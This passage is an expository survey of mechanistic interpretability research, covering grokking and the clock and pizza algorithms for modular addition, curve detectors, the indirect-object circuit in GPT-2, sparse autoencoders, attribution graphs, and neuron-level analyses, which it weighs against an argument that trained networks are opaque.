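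There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. Within about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them all, but it still did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes, and quite suddenly. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Memorisation alone could not produce answers to new sums, so the network must have learned a method.

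### Adding by rotation

The method uses angles. On a 12-hour clock, the hour hand moves a twelfth of a turn with each step. The network uses steps of k/113 of a turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With a frequency of 14, each step is about 44.6 degrees. After 113 steps, the hand has made exactly 14 turns and is back where it started, so the arithmetic wraps around at 113. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

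Let w be the angle of one step. For each frequency, the network adds a and b as follows:

1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with b.
2. It combines these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

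3. For every possible answer c, it uses another identity to compare c with the sum:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The score for c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer. For 8 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, 3 would score 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 would score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, would score −1.

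One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the waves together leaves one clear peak, at the right answer.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues split the network's internal patterns into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the numbers that represent the inputs, and the later layers used five of those six.

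The researchers then examined the weights that turn the 512 neurons' activations into 113 scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Along each direction, the sine or cosine of w(a + b) accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. The formula for the final scores accounted for 95% of the variance in those scores.

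Most individual neurons also fit the explanation. A simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.

The researchers also changed parts of the network and measured the loss, because a good fit does not prove that the network uses these waves. Before these changes, the loss was 0.00000024, meaning the network was almost certain of the right answers. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

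| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that follow the sine or cosine of w(a + b) | Falls by 77% |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions | Falls by 50% |
| Remove the ten directions | Rises to 5.27 |

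Removing everything the explanation leaves out makes the network slightly better, so it was not doing anything useful, whereas removing what the explanation describes makes the network worse than guessing. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later tested the explanation against formal criteria and confirmed it, but also found signs that it does not fully capture the network's behaviour.

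### What happened before the jump

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues find out why the network generalised so late. They took copies of the network from earlier in training and measured how well each one did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them.

For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised sums and did not use the five frequencies. The rotation method then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, although accuracy on new sums barely changed. Over the next few thousand passes the memorised sums faded and accuracy rose sharply. The likely cause is weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. Weight decay favours the rotation method because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

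Barez and colleagues describe later work that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that networks often become simpler internally as they generalise. This makes them easier to study, because a compact method is easier to find than thousands of memorised answers.

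A network may contain the method long before its answers show it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that got only 0.40% of sums right because many of their training examples had wrong labels. The researchers extracted the waves from these networks and used them to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a neuron comes to have one frequency instead of another. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and all of them grow during training. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be one that starts out strong and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are already nearly aligned. So in this simple case, people can partly explain why training produced this particular network, even though the result depends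 on random starting weights. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) argues that earlier studies had not fully explained why training on sums produces waves at all.

### The pizza algorithm

The rotation method requires multiplying sines and cosines, which a single neuron cannot do. Attention heads can, because they multiply the information from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. In the network with 113 hours, two heads do this for one frequency each. The MLP layer has to compute the other products, and Nanda and colleagues did not show how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that people knew this layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it computed the outputs from the inputs.

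In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. They fixed the attention to always give both numbers equal weight, which meant it could not multiply. The networks still learned to add, but by a different method.

On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 7 lies at 225 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. 11 and 4 also add up to 3. They lie at 330 and 120 degrees, and their midpoint lies at 45 degrees, which doubles to 90. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 fall on one line through the centre of the clock. The area closest to that line forms two opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm and called the rotation method the clock algorithm.

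The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. The formula for the scores reflects this:

score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero for opposite numbers. The clock algorithm has only the second factor. To see which formula fit, Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

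A similar network with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm. When the researchers varied the attention strength and network width, they found sharp switches between the two methods. Some networks used neither, and arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons in pizza networks double an angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and adds most to the score of the answer at twice that angle. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron for 225 degrees would mainly raise the score for 3. Together, the neurons cover all directions fairly evenly. Adding up their contributions is like measuring the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, and the exact area is

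∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle and sets a neuron's direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons thus produce the cosine that peaks at the right answer without multiplying a by b anywhere.

Yip and colleagues also found that the pizza formula was incomplete. It accounted for 86% of the variance in the full network's scores, while the clock formula accounted for 98%. The pizza formula falls short because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This weaker wave helps when two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm fails.

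### One method behind the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways to carry out the same general procedure. The procedure resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

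The theorem does not apply directly to 113, which is prime, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. For example, frequency 14 barely distinguishes answers that are 8 apart, but frequency 35 does so easily. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the clock's size, so a much larger clock needs only a few more. Their experiments with clocks of many sizes confirmed this. They expect a similar account to cover networks that combine shuffles of a list, for which researchers have proposed rival explanations.

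The simplest networks, which have one layer of neurons and no learned representation of the numbers, use every frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding layers or a learned representation reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

He and colleagues derived a formula for what the simplest networks compute. On a clock with 23 hours, the scores for 8 + 7 peak highest at 15, with two false peaks half as high at 16 (8 + 8) and 14 (7 + 7). The derivation assumes that the neurons are perfectly balanced and that they square their totals instead of setting negative totals to zero. When the researchers changed a trained network's neurons to square their totals, it still got every sum right.

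### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it can shorten a proof. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands it should be able to prove much the same with far fewer calculations. The Alignment Research Center's standard for its *AlgZoo* networks is based on a similar idea.

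Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have no MLP layer. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copy whatever gets the most attention. The researchers compared proofs that rely on this explanation to different degrees:

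| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three parts and check each one | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation saves an enormous amount of work, but the shortest proofs guarantee much less than the networks achieve. The networks' weights contain small irregularities that the explanation does not cover. These mostly do no harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could add up.

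Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with the pizza algorithm. When they checked every input, the area of the rectangles differed from the true area by 3 to 5%. From the explanation alone, they could prove only an upper bound on the error of 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied such proofs to networks trained on a wider class of mathematical operations.

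Whether people understand these networks "in full" therefore depends on the standard. They know the algorithm, which is what Creel calls functional transparency, and they can predict the effects of changes they have not tried. For example, removing frequency 35 from the network that adds on a 113-hour clock should bring the scores of answers that are wrong by 8 closer to the right answer's score. But they cannot yet explain every small error.

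### What the case means for the opacity argument

Training produced a method that nobody had built in and few people would have expected, yet researchers were able to understand it. Training alone therefore does not make a network opaque. The researchers could already add on a clock, but they had to look inside the networks to discover the clock and pizza algorithms.

However, modular addition is easy to specify, so the case does not test the opacity argument's third premise. The network used rules from trigonometry that have been in textbooks for centuries, and the researchers could test it on all 12,769 sums. Nobody can test a cat recogniser on every possible photograph, and the rules it uses may not be in any textbook.

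### Addition in language models

Language models are closer to the cases the argument is about, because they learn addition while learning to predict text, a task nobody can fully specify. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three of these models add two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

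All three represent a number by its position on several circles and on a line that shows roughly how large the number is. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, the position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the one that repeats every 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

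To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with a helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21 points. Inserting the model's own representation of the right number instead raised the score by up to 8.34 points, while inserting a curve without circles raised it by only 3.09.

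Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then construct the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When the researchers held all but about 1% of the neurons at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums. When they replaced the remaining neurons' real activations with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

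Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the helices with the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may use additional methods. Other researchers attribute arithmetic in language models to many small rules of thumb. *Close enough?* (2026) describes how noise can cause models to make mistakes in long additions by pushing the signal for a carried digit past a boundary, which makes the answer wrong by one.

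*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B does modular addition on hours, days and months. The small transformers do this in one step, on circles that match the size of the clock. Llama first does ordinary addition, using circles suited to decimal numbers, and then converts the result. To find the month seven months after August, for example, it would add 8 and 7 to get 15, then turn 15 into 3, for March. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons that the model uses for all three kinds of question.

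## Circuits recovered for tasks nobody could program

Programmers never managed to write good rules for recognising objects in photographs or for continuing a text. Networks trained on these tasks therefore allow a direct test of the opacity argument's third premise, that people cannot grasp rules they could not state beforehand. Researchers have recovered circuits from both kinds of network. But some of these circuits carry out rules that any programmer could have written, so they are weaker evidence against the premise.

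### Curve detectors in an image network

InceptionV1 is a neural network that Google researchers trained to name the main object in a photograph. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one of the network's middle layers. Each neuron responds most strongly to a curve facing a particular way, such as an arch, and less strongly as the curve rotates away from that direction. Together, the ten neurons cover nearly every direction.

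The training labels were names of objects, so the network was not explicitly trained to detect curves. Everyone knows what a curve is, but a program has to find one among pixel values whatever the colour, texture and lighting. Cammarata and colleagues call this an "arguably unsolved problem" in traditional computer vision, so it is a good test of the premise.

To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers had a program adjust a picture until the neuron's activation was as high as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the program for producing varied pictures.

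Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand, without seeing how one of the neurons had responded to them. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the neuron's preferred direction, but many weak activations came from pictures in which Cammarata had seen no curve. When the researchers traced which earlier neurons had contributed, they found faint curves in many of these pictures. Those curves may be real, but settling disagreements this way favours the neuron. When pictures are weighted by the activation they cause, clear and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy pictures.

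In a cleaner test using drawings, some simple curves produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour made little difference, and sharp angles produced weaker responses than rounded ones. But barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neuron well but doesn't cover all its irregularities.

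### Writing the curve detectors by hand

An arch consists of short, nearly straight pieces. One rises on the left, one is flat at the top, and one falls on the right. Earlier layers of InceptionV1 have neurons that respond to short lines and edges at particular angles. In simplified form, the network combines them like this:

curve activation = ReLU(sum of weight(p, θ) × line(p, θ) + constant)

Here line(p, θ) is the response to a line at angle θ in position p, and ReLU again replaces negative totals with zero. The weight is positive if that line would be part of the neuron's curve and negative if it would fit a curve facing another way.

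The network does this over several layers. Two layers before the ten neurons, some neurons respond to small nested curves. One layer before, neurons respond to single curves, but also weakly to the same curve turned upside down. The two shapes are similar, since an arch and a cup both have a flat piece in the middle. The ten neurons no longer respond to the upside-down curve.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation of curve neurons by writing a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training. They then compared how the handmade and learned curve neurons responded to drawn curves. The responses were approximately the same across a range of sizes and directions.

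This is strong evidence against the third premise. People had struggled to write a general rule for finding curves, training produced one, and people then understood it well enough to write their own version. Their version matches the learned one only approximately, and naming an object takes much more than finding curves. A defender of the premise can also point out that people already had the concept of a curve and lacked only a procedure for detecting it. The case therefore does not show that people could understand a network whose features correspond to no human concept.

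### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

The model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The scores are logarithmic, so the average gap of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark but reports an accuracy of only 79.7%. Wang and colleagues' figure is probably higher because they compared only the two names.

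To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran the model on a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output in the original run with its output from the second run, but only along a chosen path through the network. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank a lot, that path mattered. They started at the output and worked backwards. In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

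1. At "went", the word after the first "John", heads record that the previous word was "John".
2. At the second "John", some heads match the name to the first "John" and pass on its position. Others get the position from the record stored at "went".
3. At the final "to", four heads collect the information that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared. They pass it to the heads that choose the name, which then give less weight to "John".
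4. Three "name mover" heads, also at "to", give most of their weight to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Further tests supported this account. For example, each name mover head raised the score of whatever name it attended to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

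The circuit contains 26 heads. To measure its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues set the outputs of all other heads to their average values. The gap between the two names' scores was then 87% of the full model's gap.

A circuit can be highly faithful and still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. They added the backup heads to the circuit, along with two heads that lower the score of the right name. A simpler circuit without either group came closer to the full model's gap but was less complete.

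A complete circuit should respond like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. The researchers could not explain most of these sets.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model predicts the name that isn't repeated, they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct answer, a second time, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they mentioned John again instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

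They also left out the MLP layers. The model could still do the task with almost any one of these layers removed, but not with all those after the first removed. The explanation therefore covers how attention heads move information about the names, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

The recovered rule is too easy a case for the third premise, because anyone can state it and a programmer could write it in a few lines for the 15 sentence patterns in the experiment. Nobody could program the model's general ability to continue a text, though. The circuit shows that training on an unspecifiable task can produce simple rules that people can find in the model.

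### Superposition and the choice of units

Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as the parts of their circuit. MLP layers seem to need smaller parts. Single neurons are the obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts:

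| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Telephone | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adds the results. If only a car is present, the total is 1 for "car" and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative totals with zero leaves only the car. If a cat and a car are both present, each gets only 0.5. The arrangement works if the concepts rarely occur together. Someone looking only at neuron 1 would see a confusing mixture of all three concepts.

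A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the first network's activations x, turns them into a longer list of features f, and reconstructs x from that list. In a common version,

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

and training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the features' activations)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could learn one each for cats, cars and telephones.

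The choice of units of analysis can change what researchers find. The ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 left gaps at some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps of this kind and that researchers had missed when looking at individual neurons.

But autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and they may split one concept into several features. Like several other interpretability methods, they can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the large number of comparisons, found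 brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Researchers therefore need to compare even convincing results with a suitable baseline.

### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

Anthropic researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, produced individual answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it.

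The researchers trained a replacement for the MLP layers, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. In a smaller model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original half the time, on a test that left out easy words and words the original got wrong.

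For any single prompt, the researchers close the remaining gap by adding "error nodes", which contain whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gives to each earlier word. With these held fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

influence = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

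If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of such contributions. The network of these contributions is called an attribution graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the least important connections, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

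The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

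### Planning a rhyme

Writing verse is closer to the tasks the opacity argument is about, because nobody can define a good poem. When the researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", which helps lead up to "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to produce the line without planning ahead and select a rhyme only at the end.

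When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Suppressing them at other words had no effect on the ending. In 25 other poems, the researchers planted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems, either because the model does not always plan or because the replacement model lacks the necessary features.

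With this method, the researchers found a strategy they had not expected but could easily understand. This finding does not explain how the model finds a sensible line that leads to the chosen word, which is most of the work of writing the couplet. A programmer who knew only to choose the rhyme first still could not write a program that composes verse.

Another case suggests that some mechanisms work across many inputs. Claude used many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms found in an English prompt, it produced synonyms in all three languages. The replacement had to be six times as strong as normal. The graphs also missed an important step. The features for opposites act partly by changing which words the attention heads focus on, and the method copies these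 attention patterns without explaining them.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate for one method and one set of prompts, so it does not mean that a quarter of the model is understandable. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does. They write that describing a mechanism faithfully would apparently take an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

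### Counting characters on a curve

Some mechanisms are easier to understand as shapes than as lists of features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to start a new line in fixed-width text. If each line holds 60 characters and the current one has 52, there is room for a space and a seven-letter word but not an eight-letter one. A program given the next word can easily check whether it fits. The model has to predict the word, and it receives text as tokens, which don't directly show how many characters they contain.

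The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position on a curve in its activation space, with similar totals close together. Individual features respond to particular ranges along the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. The curve shows that these features all measure one quantity, although they would look like many separate detectors to someone who examined only the features.

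Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left. Roughly, a head rotates the position for the current count to line up with the position for a slightly larger line width. A close match means the line is nearly full. The model can then compare the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a 2026 follow-up, describes the same kind of curve in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the part of the activations that held the character count had no effect. As the curve formed, the model began to predict line breaks accurately and came to depend on that part.

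As with the repeated names, a programmer could have written the underlying rule. The model represents and compares the numbers in a much less familiar way, but people can still describe it with ordinary geometry.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to choose "are" after "The parents" and "has" or "have" after longer phrases, such as "The secretaries near the cars".

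Earlier comparisons had measured the output of an MLP layer after it had mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method to estimate how much each neuron mattered. They scored circuits by

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

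where "nothing" means that every unit they are studying has its average value. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons also removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, and the neurons need no second network and leave no reconstruction error.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, the lead researcher on the curve detectors, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable.

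Cammarata thinks many neurons looked arbitrary because researchers had not seen how the neurons developed. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", but it is what "diy" stands for.

The essay also withdraws an early example of superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this as a way of storing the car feature for later layers. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads the car feature out. When InceptionV1 was retrained with a better architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the retrained model the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

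These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations researchers include. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper, tested neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does and checked what another model could do with it:

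- It could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds right, but telling relevant text from random text is fairly easy, and the imitation test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really do have unrelated functions.

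Anthropic published similar results later in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about password-cracking software and the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. The neuron would look arbitrary if it were described only by the texts that activate it.

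Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to find harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

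These results weaken the case that networks scramble their concepts, but the networks are still large. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has many more neurons.

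### One behaviour and the whole network

Researchers rebuilt a mechanism by hand in only one of these cases, the curve detectors. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small are 18% of its attention heads, but the explanation covers only what they do in one kind of sentence. They may do other things elsewhere. For instance, the heads that find the record stored at "went" were already known for a different job, continuing repeated sequences. Likewise, the 200 neurons in Llama explain how it chooses between singular and plural verbs in a few sentence patterns, not how it decides what to say.

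An attribution graph covers even less, because its error nodes and attention patterns are specific to a single prompt. Researchers can look for the same features in other graphs, as they did with the three languages. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the replacement model's weights directly, which would cover all prompts at once. This worked for the task of adding small numbers, but the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs.

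Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 comes closest to an explanation of a whole network for a task nobody could program. But we can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. By Beisbart's standard, someone who understood the network could work out, without running it, how a change to the photograph or to a group of neurons would affect its answer. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues allow such predictions for single neurons. Replying to the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the field also hoped to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit in an unusual situation.

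The curve detectors refute the third premise if it is meant to cover every rule that people could not state. The language circuits add less, because most of the rules recovered from them are simple. This may partly reflect the methods, since rules with a few clear steps are the easiest to find and test. A defender of the premise can therefore still hold that the rules behind the other three quarters of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts are beyond human understanding. But the method's failures are weak evidence for that view. The method cannot explain why attention heads focus on particular words, so it would miss even a simple rule that worked by directing attention.

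## Many networks for one task, and many explanations for one network

Researchers who recover a circuit have explained only one network, and another network trained on the same task may work differently, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. The conclusion of the opacity argument covers every system learned for a task we cannot specify. But if one network is unreadable and another that does the same task equally well is easy to read, the task cannot be what makes the first one opaque.

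### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The examples do not determine a single solution, even if people can say exactly what counts as success.

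One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the first case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.2 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, but infections peak at about 0.4% of the population with the first pair of values and about 15% with the second.

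D'Amour and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. On a collection of objects photographed in unusual settings, two copies labelled about half the pictures differently, compared with a quarter for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. An explanation of how one copy recognises a teapot may therefore be wrong for another.

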